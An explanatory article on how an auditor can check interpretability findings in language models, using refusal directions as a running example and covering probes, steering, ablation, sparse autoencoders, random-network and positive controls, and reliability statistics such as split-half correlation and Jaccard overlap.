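# How to check an interpretability finding in a language model before trusting it

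## What an interpretability finding claims, and what could make it fail

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network while it turns an input into an output. Training sets a language model's millions or billions of weights automatically, so nobody writes down how the finished model does a task, and researchers have to work it out afterwards. They record the numbers the model computes along the way, look for structure in them, and change some of them to see what happens to the output. An interpretability finding is a claim about the model's internals based on such measurements, for instance "this direction encodes refusal" or "these attention heads do the task".

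*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) notes that people increasingly propose using interpretability for safety audits and regulatory compliance, and warns that unstable single estimates can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety. An auditor deciding whether to rely on a finding usually has one checkpoint (one saved set of model weights) and a paper that states the finding in a sentence or two, often combining more than one claim.

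### The basic tools, with one example

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that, in each of 13 open chat models, a single direction governs whether the model refuses a request.

To see what "direction" means here, start with how the model computes. A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer and token it computes an activation, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer adds its result to what came before, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe one layer in two steps, which in simplified notation are:

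h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream as it enters the layer. Attn is a set of attention heads that work in parallel. Each head assigns a weight to each token so far and moves information from the heavily weighted ones to the current token. In the refusal example, a head might carry information from a dangerous word in the request to the end of the prompt, where the reply begins. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each token separately.

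An activation is a point in a space with many dimensions, and a refusal direction is an arrow in that space. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed refusal directions in three chat models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They took 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 harmless ones, recorded the activation at one fixed layer and token position, averaged each group, and subtracted one average from the other. They then scaled the difference to length one to get the direction r.

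A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to predict a property from a layer's activations. In the example, they would train it on activations from prompts labeled "refused" or "answered". If it predicts the label well on new prompts, that layer contains information about refusal.

A steering vector is added to a model's activations while the model writes its reply. Steering with the refusal direction r changes an activation x to x′ = x + αr, where α sets the strength. As α grows, the model refuses more often and begins to refuse harmless requests too.

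Ablation removes part of a model's computation. To ablate the refusal direction r, researchers subtract the part of each activation x that lies along it: x′ = x − (x·r)r. They can also switch off a whole attention head. In patching, they save an activation from one prompt and use it to replace the activation at the same place while the model processes another prompt. If an activation from a refused request makes the model refuse a harmless one, that place in the network affects refusal.

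A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network trained on a model's activations. It rewrites each activation as a combination of a few active features from a large learned dictionary, each with its own direction. To find refusal features, Joad and colleagues compared how often each feature was active on harmful prompts the model refused and on harmless prompts it answered.

A circuit is a subset of the model's components, and the connections between them, that is supposed to carry out a behaviour. A refusal circuit would include the attention heads that detect harmful content, the layers that write the refusal direction into the residual stream, and the later components that respond to that direction.

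### Three claims in one sentence

The claim "this direction encodes refusal" may mean that another analyst who runs the same procedure on the same checkpoint will get the same answer. It may mean that this checkpoint uses the direction when it refuses. Or it may mean that the finding holds for models trained this way, including models that nobody has examined.

The easiest claim to check is that the measurement repeats. The auditor draws fresh prompts, computes the direction again and compares the two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Joad and colleagues built separate sets of 32 and 32 prompts for this purpose wherever they had enough data. The auditor should decide beforehand whether the direction or its effect has to repeat, because the effect can repeat even when the direction does not. Braun's (2025) master's thesis,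 *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used seven types of prompt to build steering vectors for the same behaviours in one 7-billion-parameter chat model. The vectors pointed in different directions yet steered about equally well, which supports the claim that a behaviour responds to steering but not the claim that any one vector is the direction for it.

Showing that a finding is true of the checkpoint takes more than repeating the experiment. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal to show what each kind of evidence can establish. A probe that predicts refusal shows that refusal is decodable from a layer, but not that the model's later computation depends on that information. An earlier layer might hold some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. Steering or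 patching can also show that a change at this place alters refusal under the conditions tested. It does not establish that this is *the* refusal mechanism, because other pathways may produce the same behaviour. The hardest question is whether the model would have refused a particular prompt if the activation had been different. Even a good answer for one prompt is little evidence about the next.

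The results of Joad and colleagues show why it matters whether a paper claims to have found "a refusal direction" or "the refusal direction". They computed 11 directions for different sorts of non-compliance, including responses to requests that were unsafe, too vague to answer, or beyond the model's abilities. In the Gemma model, cosine similarities between the directions were typically only 0.4 to 0.6. Steering along any of them had much the same effect on how often the model refused, although the style of the refusals differed. When they ablated the safety direction, the models still refused about 30 to 50 per cent of the time on the groups unrelated to safety. The claim that adding this direction increases refusal is therefore well supported in these three models, but the claim that refusal is this direction is too strong. Barez and colleagues caution more generally that a direction that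 steers refusal need not be the only representation of it, or a complete one.

Knowing that a part of a model matters is also not enough to know what it does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from neuroscience. If experimenters briefly silence a certain brain region in a zebra finch, the bird's song breaks down at once, but after permanent damage to the region, the song recovers. The sudden silencing had disturbed downstream regions, so its effect didn't reliably show what the silenced region does. In language models too, later components can partly compensate after researchers ablate an attention head. An auditor who reads that a head "computes" refusal should therefore ask what the head would have to do if that were true, which later quantities should then change under ablation, and which should stay the same.

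The wording of papers does not always distinguish these claims. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that roughly half can be read as stronger than the evidence supports. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", and they attribute the gap more to unsettled vocabulary than to bad findings. An auditor can restate the finding in the weakest form that the experiments support and check that version first.

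The claim about models trained this way needs evidence from several models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, and asks what we can infer about the wider population from a result in one instance. Arditi and colleagues' results on 13 models from five families are good evidence that the method finds a usable direction in many chat models. But if a company retrained one of those models from new initial parameters, the new model might have a direction with different properties, and tests on the released version alone cannot rule that out.

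Researchers also have to say what would count as the same finding in another model. Trott proposes several standards: two components may do the same job, sit at a similar depth, appear at a similar stage of training, or connect to other components in the same way. An auditor can compare refusal directions by function, for example by computing the direction afresh in each model and checking whether it has a similar effect on refusals. Comparing the raw numbers doesn't help, because a coordinate in the residual stream has no fixed meaning across training runs.

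### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent a measurement's results are when someone repeats it. Validity is whether those results show what researchers say they show. Evidence for one does not establish the other.

A refusal direction can be reliable and still carry the wrong label. In ordinary test sets, the harmful requests are mostly the ones the model refuses, so a direction that separates answered requests from refused ones also roughly separates harmless requests from harmful ones. New prompts of the same kind would give the same ambiguous direction. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) presents evidence that chat models represent the two separately. Activations cluster by whether the request is harmful at the last token of the instruction, and by whether the model will refuse at the template tokens that follow. Steering along the harmfulness direction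 can also produce refusals, so a successful steering test does not show which of the two directions an analyst has found. The paper distinguished them with a task designed so that they would push the reply opposite ways, and they did.

In the best-known early case, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Their paper, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, used the common method of picking one neuron (a single coordinate of the activation), finding the sentences that activate it most, and looking for a theme. On questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 in the final layer seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. When the same model was tested on sentences from Wikipedia, the neuron's top examples described historical events, and many began with a date. On novels, they were sentences in which somebody takes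 out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

Neuron 221 was not unusual. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. For 25 randomly chosen neurons, both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets made from the sentences that activated each neuron most, compared with 14 per cent of the sets made from random sentences. Each neuron showed about 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the study's four datasets. Both annotators also found patterns in 82 per cent of the sets for random directions, an early sign that such methods need a baseline from cases with nothing to find.

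Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's activation space. Each dataset occupies its own region of that space, and similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. An analyst who drew more Quora questions would probably have found songs again, and this reliable result would have strengthened belief in a wrong label. Bolukbasi and colleagues also found some directions along which certain words became steadily more or less frequent in more than one dataset, so not all such labels are meaningless. They advised testing a hypothesis on several datasets before believing it.

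How widely this problem applies is debatable. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote one particular next token. It suggests that the illusion may not affect them because they have a narrower job and because the example prompts for each neuron came from at least two parts of a varied text collection. The paper acknowledges that a neuron could still mislead if its strongest activations occur in only one kind of text. The annotation study was small, covered one model, and examined earlier layers only informally.

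Researchers probably often run a sound intervention, with sensible controls, only once and on one sample of prompts. If they see a clear effect, their interpretation may well be right, but they don't yet know whether a second sample would show an effect of similar size, or even lead them to choose the same component.

A good score on a standard metric does not fill either gap by itself. One family of methods searches for a match between a model's activations and the steps of a hypothesised algorithm, and scores the alignment. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) points out that a high score can reflect a spurious match that the optimiser learned. It also reports that papers in the field lack sections on the assumptions behind their causal claims, although its sample of ten papers was hand-picked and its check of thirty more relied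 on abstracts and metadata.

### What can vary, and what one checkpoint allows

An auditor faces six sources of variation.

| What may vary | In the refusal example | Is one checkpoint enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts sampled | A new set of refusal prompts and harmless prompts, or prompts from another dataset | Yes |
| Analysis settings | Layer, token position, steering strength, the rule for counting a reply as a refusal | Yes |
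| The tool's own training | A probe or SAE trained again with another seed, or on other text | Yes, with enough computing power |
| The language model's seed | The same architecture and data, with other random choices in training | No |
| The training recipe | Other data, or another method of safety training | No |
| The model family | A Llama model in place of a Gemma model | No |

An experiment's settings deserve more scrutiny than they usually get, because the finding may depend on them. Arditi and colleagues computed a candidate direction for every layer and every token position after the instruction, then kept the one that performed best on validation prompts. This procedure is reasonable, but with another validation set they might have chosen a different direction. Results can also depend on how refusals are counted. Arditi and colleagues searched for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry",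 while Joad and colleagues used a trained classifier.

A finding that relies on an SAE also depends on the choices made in training the SAE. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which a refusal feature identified from chat-formatted data failed to generalise when the same language model processed ordinary web text. The auditor can test for this by training another SAE, without changing the language model, but training is expensive and people often use an SAE that somebody else has released. Joad and colleagues found no public SAE for their exact Qwen model, so they left that model out of the SAE part of their study.

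To check whether a finding depends on the language model's own random seed, the auditor needs checkpoints from training runs repeated with different seeds, and few developers publish them. Trott worked with nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, a family of open research models, but the largest had 410 million parameters, a small fraction of the size of the chat models above. Fine-tuning an existing checkpoint takes less compute than retraining and produces new checkpoints, but they all share the same original training run.

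Auditors usually test other companies' released models instead of training the original recipe again with a new seed. This doesn't isolate the effect of the seed, because a Llama model differs from a Gemma model in family, recipe and seed all at once. It is encouraging if the finding holds in both. If it fails in one, the auditor cannot tell which difference was responsible, or whether a second run of the original recipe would have failed too.

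## Can the method tell a trained model from noise?

Interpretability methods nearly always return something, whether or not the model contains anything worth finding. A probe returns an accuracy, an SAE returns a dictionary of features, and a search for important attention heads returns a list of heads. So an auditor's first check is a negative control, which means running the same pipeline on a case with nothing to find and comparing the two results. This requires only the checkpoint and the code behind the finding. The spread of results over many control runs is called the null.

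To test the claim that a direction encodes refusal, the auditor could shuffle the labels "refused" and "answered" among the prompts and recompute the direction. They could steer the model with random directions of the same length. They could also replace the trained weights with random numbers and train a probe on that network's activations. Each control removes something different, so a finding can pass one and fail another.

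*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a steering result that failed a random-direction control. In an early experiment, steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along a harmfulness direction flipped 23 per cent of its replies between complying and refusing, which suggested that the direction affects the decision. Reblitz-Richardson then repeated the test on 100 prompts, adding 20 random directions of equal length for comparison. The harmfulness direction now flipped no replies, while random directions at the 95th percentile flipped 61 per cent at the lower steering strength and 83 per cent at the higher one. The random directions did this by erasing the model's preferences between the two replies, which were mostly slight. The harmfulness direction did shift those preferences consistently towards the safe side, so it may still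 have a specific effect, but counting flipped replies was a poor way to detect it.

### The dead-salmon argument

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis at the time found spots in its brain whose signal appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. The researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. The position paper *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem. It defines a dead salmon as a case where researchers run a full analysis on a system they know lacks the relevant mechanism and still get an explanation.

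The paper's example is BERT with random weights, processing 300 sentences from film reviews. Without a correction for multiple tests, several components of the activations correlate with whether the review is positive, and a probe predicts this better than chance. According to the paper, a standard correction would remove these correlations, but a harder case is a result that is far above chance and no better than the result from a random network. Correcting for multiple tests doesn't help there, because the effect is real. A random network still preserves some information about its input words, and words such as "awful" predict a bad review.

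The proposed remedy is a hypothesis test. The auditor computes a score T for the finding in the trained model, such as probe accuracy, then builds B random versions of the network and runs the whole method on each. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least T) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a finding can pass at the usual 5 per cent threshold only if the trained model beats all 20. An auditor who tests twelve layers and corrects for this by dividing the threshold by twelve needs at least 239 random networks. Using that many is practical for a probe on a small model, but rarely for an SAE.

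*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks, with 20 random networks each:

- **Sentiment in BERT.** Probes on every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but the test could not distinguish any layer from the random networks. The gap did grow in later layers.
- **Parts of speech in BERT.** Only the middle layers beat the random networks, and by much less than they beat the simple baseline of always guessing the commonest label.
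- **Locations of places in Pythia-160M.** The word embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) already contained information about latitude and longitude. The final layers still clearly beat networks that kept these embeddings but had random layers above them.

So only some findings pass the control. The sentiment result shows that above-chance accuracy on this task is weak evidence that training created a representation of sentiment in BERT, though BERT may still have one.

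The paper's broader proposal is to treat every explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first state which questions the explanation should answer, what form it may take, and how they will measure its errors. For refusal, the questions might be how often the model refuses after various interventions, and the permitted explanations might be single directions. The quality of an explanation e is then its average error over the questions q:

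L(e) = average over q of D(the model's actual answer to q, the answer that e predicts)

where D measures the difference between two answers. Researchers would report this error with its uncertainty and compare the explanation with explicit alternatives, one of which is that the same result arises from random computation. The paper calls passing that comparison a low bar, since several incompatible explanations may all beat a random network.

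### Sparse autoencoders on untrained language models

SAEs need this control badly, because people tend to judge them by whether their features look meaningful. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several damaged versions of each:

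- one with every weight matrix redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of the trained values;
- one with the same treatment, except that it kept the trained embeddings and the matrix that turns the final activation into a prediction;
- the original model at step 0, before any training;
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that even the same word had a different vector each time.

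They scored the features automatically. A language model read examples of text that activated a feature and wrote an explanation of the feature. A model then read the explanation alongside examples with some tokens marked, and judged which examples had the right tokens marked. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each SAE's score came from 100 randomly chosen features.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the three randomised networks overlapped, while the noise version stayed near chance. The trained and randomised networks also tended to be closer to each other than to the noise version on measures of how well the SAE reconstructed the activations. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, and Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study in which explanation scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers.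 The failure to separate trained from randomised networks therefore depends on the model, and it was worst in the largest one they tested.

What did separate the networks was the variety of tokens that activated each feature. Heap and colleagues took the examples that activated a feature most and computed the share p(t) of its total activation that fell on each distinct token t. The entropy of these shares,

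H = −Σ p(t) log p(t)

is zero if the feature responds to a single token and rises as its activation spreads over many. In the trained models, entropy increased from layer to layer. In the randomised models it tended to stay low, so their features mostly detected one or a few particular tokens. It is easy to write an accurate explanation of a feature that fires only on one word, which helps explain the high scores. Entropy is no test of meaning by itself, however, because the noise version had high entropy too. It is informative only alongside a good explanation score.

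Heap and colleagues suggest two reasons why a random network yields readable features. Language may already have the sparse structure that SAEs are designed to find, with each concept appearing rarely, and random layers may preserve that structure. Random layers may also make activations sparser. Their toy experiments gave some support to both but did not distinguish between them. They stress that their results don't show that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. They tested only one model family and used a single model to write the feature explanations.

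*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found similarly high explanation scores for SAEs trained on a random GPT-2, but retraining with another seed did not reproduce the features. An auditor who has several SAEs for the same layer can therefore check whether features reappear, as a second way to tell a trained network from a random one.

Some methods pass the random-network control fairly well. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in small groups of raw activation coordinates instead of training an SAE. Its detection score, where 0.5 is again chance, was 0.80 for a trained Qwen model and 0.61 for the same architecture with random weights. The scores were 0.76 and 0.60 for Gemma, and 0.84 and 0.68 for Mistral. None of the 175 features tested in the random Qwen and Gemma networks reached the paper's threshold of 0.75, but 11 did in the random Mistral network,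 a false-positive rate of about 6 per cent. The paper tested only one random initialisation of each model.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

The studies above randomise the language model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and randomised parts of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which decides how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions:

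z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the activation, z the list of feature strengths (mostly zeros), and x̂ the reconstruction. If the learned directions are the model's real features, an SAE with random directions should do much worse. Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines. The first fixes the decoder at random directions and trains the rest, while the second fixes the encoder instead. The third trains the decoder but keeps each direction's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or above.

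They compared these with ordinary SAEs at two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one of Llama-3-8B. The table gives averages over three seeds for one common type of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma. Explained variance measures reconstruction, from 0 for predicting the average activation to 1 for a perfect copy. Probing measures how well the single best feature predicts a concept such as sentiment or programming language, where 0.5 is chance. Editing tests whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing other facts about Paris.

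| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe 200 features from each SAE and then use each description to predict which texts would activate that feature. In a single run, the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the one with a nearly fixed decoder scored 0.88. Some features from the partly random SAEs looked abstract, such as one for words expressing kindness.

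Their conclusion that the baselines match fully trained SAEs is fair for the explanation scores but too generous to the baselines on the other measures. The main comparisons take the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline in the table comes close to the trained SAE on all three. Across all layers and models, trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

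The editing scores are also hard to interpret. The measure averages whether the target fact changed and whether the other facts stayed the same, so an edit that does nothing can score about 0.5. One of the frozen SAEs on Llama failed completely, with an explained variance of zero and probing at chance, and still scored 0.485 on editing. The fully trained SAE in that comparison scored 0.527, so the measure could barely distinguish the two at that layer. At layer 12 of Gemma, however, the drop from 0.72 to 0.55 is most of the way down to the score of an edit that does nothing.

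The nearly fixed decoder, which does best of the three, is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a new direction perpendicular to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That leaves considerable room to learn, and the encoder can learn too. Korznikov and colleagues partly address this concern by tightening the limit to 0.95. Explained variance then fell to 0.69, but probing stayed at 0.64 and editing at 0.68.

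These same studies also partly support SAEs. Trained SAEs usually outperform the baselines, and features from trained language models respond to a wider variety of tokens than those from random ones. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess-playing models, where SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Another possible defence is that features carry meaning in groups rather than individually. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by probing with the five best features, and the trained SAEs led the best baseline by 3 to 8 per cent, which they consider small. They add that this defence would not justify the usual practice of labelling and steering individual features. They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict against SAEs themselves.

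An auditor who reads that an SAE has "interpretable features" should therefore ask for the baseline's score too. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three baselines on the same data and settings, repeating them with several seeds where possible, and comparing the SAE with the baselines separately on each measure. Each SAE took them about 12 hours to train on one high-end GPU.

### Positive controls

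A method can also miss something that is there. To test for this, the auditor needs a positive control, a case where that thing is known to be present.

One way to test a method is to run it on artificial data whose true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 random feature directions, with about 20 active at a time. They trained four types of SAE on this data and gave each the correct number of features and the correct level of sparsity. When every feature was equally common, three of the four types explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions. One of these three found 3 of the 3,200, counting a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a match. The fourth type, TopK, which allows exactly k active features at a time, found 99.9 per cent. TopK's success shows that the directions could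 be recovered from this data, so the data doesn't explain why the other three types failed.

In a more realistic version, some features were much more common than others. Each of the four SAE types explained 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them the most common ones. An SAE that reconstructs activations well may therefore have no feature for the rare behaviour an auditor is looking for.

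Researchers can also build more elaborate tests with known answers. They can compile a short program into a transformer's weights, so that they know the circuit in advance, or train a model organism with a known hidden behaviour. But a method that succeeds on these tests may not succeed on ordinary models. For example, TopK's advantage in the artificial test disappeared on real Gemma activations, where its partly random versions were again competitive with the trained one.

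The other approach is to use something already well established in the model under study. Reblitz-Richardson wanted to know whether the directions involved in refusal lie inside the part of activation space that represents moral content. That part was a subspace spanned by three directions, each the difference between average activations on two kinds of moral text. The score for any direction d of length one is the length of its shadow on the subspace:

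s = ‖Vᵀd‖

where the columns of V are three perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace. A score of 1 means that d lies entirely inside the subspace, and 0 means that it is perpendicular to it. A low score for a refusal direction would suggest that refusal does not use moral content.

For the positive control, Reblitz-Richardson held out known moral directions one at a time and scored them in the same way, expecting high scores. At the last token before the reply in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open chat model, they scored between 0.40 and 0.47. Random directions with the same covariance as the model's real activations formed the null distribution, whose 95th percentile was 0.557. The test therefore could not distinguish known moral directions from random ones at this token, so a score of 0.3 for a refusal direction there would not have shown that it lacked moral content.

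The reason is that activations at this token vary in very few dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson measured this with the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal axes of the activations. If the variance is spread evenly over n axes, PR equals n, and if one axis holds nearly all of it, PR is close to 1. At this token PR was 14.7, although the activations have thousands of coordinates. A random direction in a space of n dimensions typically scores about √(3/n) on a three-dimensional subspace. With n = 4,000 that is about 0.03, so a moral direction would stand out easily. With n = 14.7 it is about 0.45, right where the known moral directions fell.

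The same test did work at the tokens of the request, where the activations vary in more dimensions, so an auditor can measure there instead. A low participation ratio is only a warning, because whether the test is usable depends on how the positive control compares with the null. In GPT-OSS-20B, the activations at the token where the reply begins varied in about as few dimensions, but the test remained usable, with the known moral directions scoring 0.53 against a null of 0.48.

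A positive control can also show whether an intervention works. When Reblitz-Richardson patched activations in Llama between prompts with different content, refusal changed erratically, which suggested that the patch was broken. But the same patch changed the model's moral judgement in a consistent direction, so it was working. Refusal had little room to rise because the model already refused 83 to 100 per cent of the prompts.

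All of this comes from a single author's research program on four open models. Each failure appeared in one or two of the models, and the case of the undetectable moral directions appeared in only one. The study reports only the failures that somebody noticed, so we don't know how many its checks missed. Reblitz-Richardson presents the checks as worth testing elsewhere.

### When a few coordinates spoil the null

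A null can also fail when a few coordinates of the activations take enormous values, as they do in the residual stream of many language models. Reblitz-Richardson found that the coordinate with the most variance held 59 per cent of the total in Qwen2.5-7B and 32 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 1.4 per cent in OLMo.

Random directions that match this covariance nearly all point along the giant coordinate, so they all score high on the moral subspace if it includes some of that coordinate. In Qwen, the 95th percentile of the null rose to 0.92, and a direction would have had to lie almost entirely inside the subspace to exceed that threshold. The problem was worse when comparing two directions, where the 95th percentile of the null was a cosine similarity of 0.995. An auditor who checked only whether findings beat the null would have rejected nearly all of them, and the software would have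 given no error.

The main fix is to put all coordinates on the same scale by dividing each one by its standard deviation. The auditor estimates the standard deviations from activations at the same kind of token and in the same prompt format, then recomputes both the directions and the null. This raised the participation ratio from 1.0 to 39 in Qwen and from 1.5 to 89 in Llama. OLMo, which had no giant coordinate, served as a check on the fix, and its result was the same before and after.

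Rescaling does not help when the activations are narrow for a reason other than a few large coordinates. At OLMo's last token before the reply, the largest coordinate held only 0.2 per cent of the variance, and the null stayed at 0.52 after rescaling. Rescaling can also weaken a real signal that lies along a high-variance direction. As a second check, Reblitz-Richardson removed every coordinate that held more than 5 per cent of the variance. In one test of refusal, the two fixes gave opposite results: refusal scored above its controls after rescaling (0.20 against 0.10) and below them after removal (0.21 against 0.45 to 0.55). When the results conflict like this, the auditor should change the token or the prompt format rather than pick whichever fix supports the finding.

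### Choosing a null

A useful way to choose a control is to write down the least interesting explanation that could produce the same result, then build a case where that explanation is true and the finding is false, keeping everything else the same.

| Null | What it leaves in place | What a finding shows if it beats the null |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The trained model and the prompts | The result is not just a probe fitting chance patterns |
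| Random directions of matched length and covariance | The trained model | This direction differs from an arbitrary one |
| All weights random | The architecture and the text | Training the language model contributed |
| Random layers above trained embeddings | What the model stores about single tokens | The trained layers contributed |
| SAE with random parts | The language model's real activations | Training the SAE's directions or encoder contributed |
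| Partly trained checkpoint | Whatever the model had learned by then | Later training contributed |

A null is too easy to beat if it destroys structure that the dull explanation relies on. If Heap and colleagues had compared the trained model only with their noise version, the explanation scores would have seemed to work perfectly. The scores failed only against random networks that still gave each word a consistent vector. Shuffled labels can also be too easy a null for probes, because a probe that reads off individual words will do better on the real labels than on shuffled ones even if the model's training contributed nothing.

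A null is too hard to beat if it keeps some of the structure the finding describes. A partly trained checkpoint may already contain the mechanism, and an SAE whose decoder can still change during training may have learned some real features. Failing to beat such a null is only weak evidence against the finding. If the positive control, a known case, cannot beat the null either, the null or the measurement is unsuitable.

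The choice of random weights also matters. Redrawing the weights with their trained mean and variance keeps activations at a realistic size, while using the weights from before training (step 0) may not. Heap and colleagues found that their redrawn models resembled the trained ones more closely than the step-0 models did, so redrawing is the stricter test.

Some findings can't be checked against a network with random weights. Such a network produces gibberish, so nobody can measure whether a direction makes it refuse less often. The auditor instead has to compare a direction used for steering or ablation with random directions in the trained model, and a circuit with random circuits of the same size.

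Beating a null rules out only the explanation that the auditor built into it. The label may still be wrong. For example, a direction that represents harmfulness but is labeled "refusal" would probably beat shuffled labels, random directions and a random network. To catch that mistake, the auditor needs prompts that involve harmfulness or refusal but not both, such as harmless requests that the model refuses.

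## Does the measurement repeat in the same model?

A finding that beats its null on one set of prompts may still change on another. The auditor next repeats the measurement on the same checkpoint, first with new prompts and then, if the finding relies on a trained tool such as an SAE, with a retrained tool. New prompts come first because they take much less work than training a new SAE.

The auditor first decides from the paper's claim what has to repeat. If a paper names twelve attention heads that perform a task, repeating the measurement should find roughly the same twelve. If it claims only that heads in the later layers contribute most to the task, finding a different twelve in those layers would still support the claim.

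### Splitting and resampling the prompts

Split-half testing needs no new data. Suppose an analyst used 200 prompts to score 144 attention heads by how much ablating each one reduces refusal. The auditor shuffles the prompts, divides them into two sets of 100, runs the whole procedure on each set, and computes the correlation r between the two lists of 144 scores. Scores from 100 prompts are noisier than scores from 200, so r understates the reliability of the full analysis. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

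r_full = 2r / (1 + r)

With a split-half correlation of 0.6, the estimated reliability for all 200 prompts is 2(0.6)/(1.6) = 0.75. The general version, for k times as many prompts as in one half, is

r_k = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Reaching a reliability of 0.9 would take k = 6, or 600 prompts.

The formula assumes that the errors in the two halves are independent and about equally large. The errors aren't independent if the analyst used all 200 prompts to choose a layer and the auditor keeps that choice, so the auditor has to choose the layer again within each half. Near-copies cause the same problem, so harmful requests that differ only in one noun should all go into the same half. A single split may also be lucky, so averaging over many random splits is better.

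The bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary between samples of the same size. The auditor draws N prompts at random with replacement from the original N, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and reruns the procedure on them. After a hundred or more resamples, the range of the middle 95 per cent of the results is an approximate 95 per cent confidence interval for a quantity such as the drop in refusals after an ablation. Because the bootstrap only reuses the auditor's prompts, it can't show how the result would change on kinds of prompt missing from the sample.

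When the result is a set, such as the heads or connections in a circuit, the usual measure of agreement is the Jaccard overlap, the size of the intersection divided by the size of the union:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard overlap, J, is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Two sets of equal size share a fraction 2J/(1 + J) of their members, so sets with an overlap of 0.5 share two thirds. The Spearman–Brown correction does not apply to these overlaps, although its formula looks similar.

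Researchers often report that the overlap between two circuits is above chance, which is a weak standard. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that many circuit studies use, has 32,491 possible edges (connections between components). Two circuits of 100 edges chosen at random would share 100 × 100 / 32,491 ≈ 0.31 edges on average. Together they would have nearly 200 distinct edges, so the expected overlap, shared edges divided by distinct edges, is about 0.0015. An overlap of 0.05 would be more than thirty times chance, but about 90 of the 100 edges in each circuit would be missing from the other.

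A stricter baseline uses random circuits drawn only from edges an analysis might plausibly select. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* collected 330 circuits for one task in GPT-2 small, varying the prompts and the analysis settings, and together they contained only 464 distinct edges. Two random circuits of 100 edges from that pool would overlap by about 0.12. Chance overlap is also higher for components than for edges, because a model has fewer components. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, and two random sets of 50 of these 156 components overlap by about 0.19. The auditor should therefore report both the overlap and the baseline, not just their ratio.

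### How circuits change with the prompts

Automated circuit discovery usually has three steps. The analyst scores every edge on each prompt, averages the scores over the prompts, and keeps the edges with the largest averages. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* measured how much variation arises along the way. The exact score of edge e on one prompt comes from patching:

S(e) = Y(x, activation of e from x_corr) − Y(x, activation of e from x)

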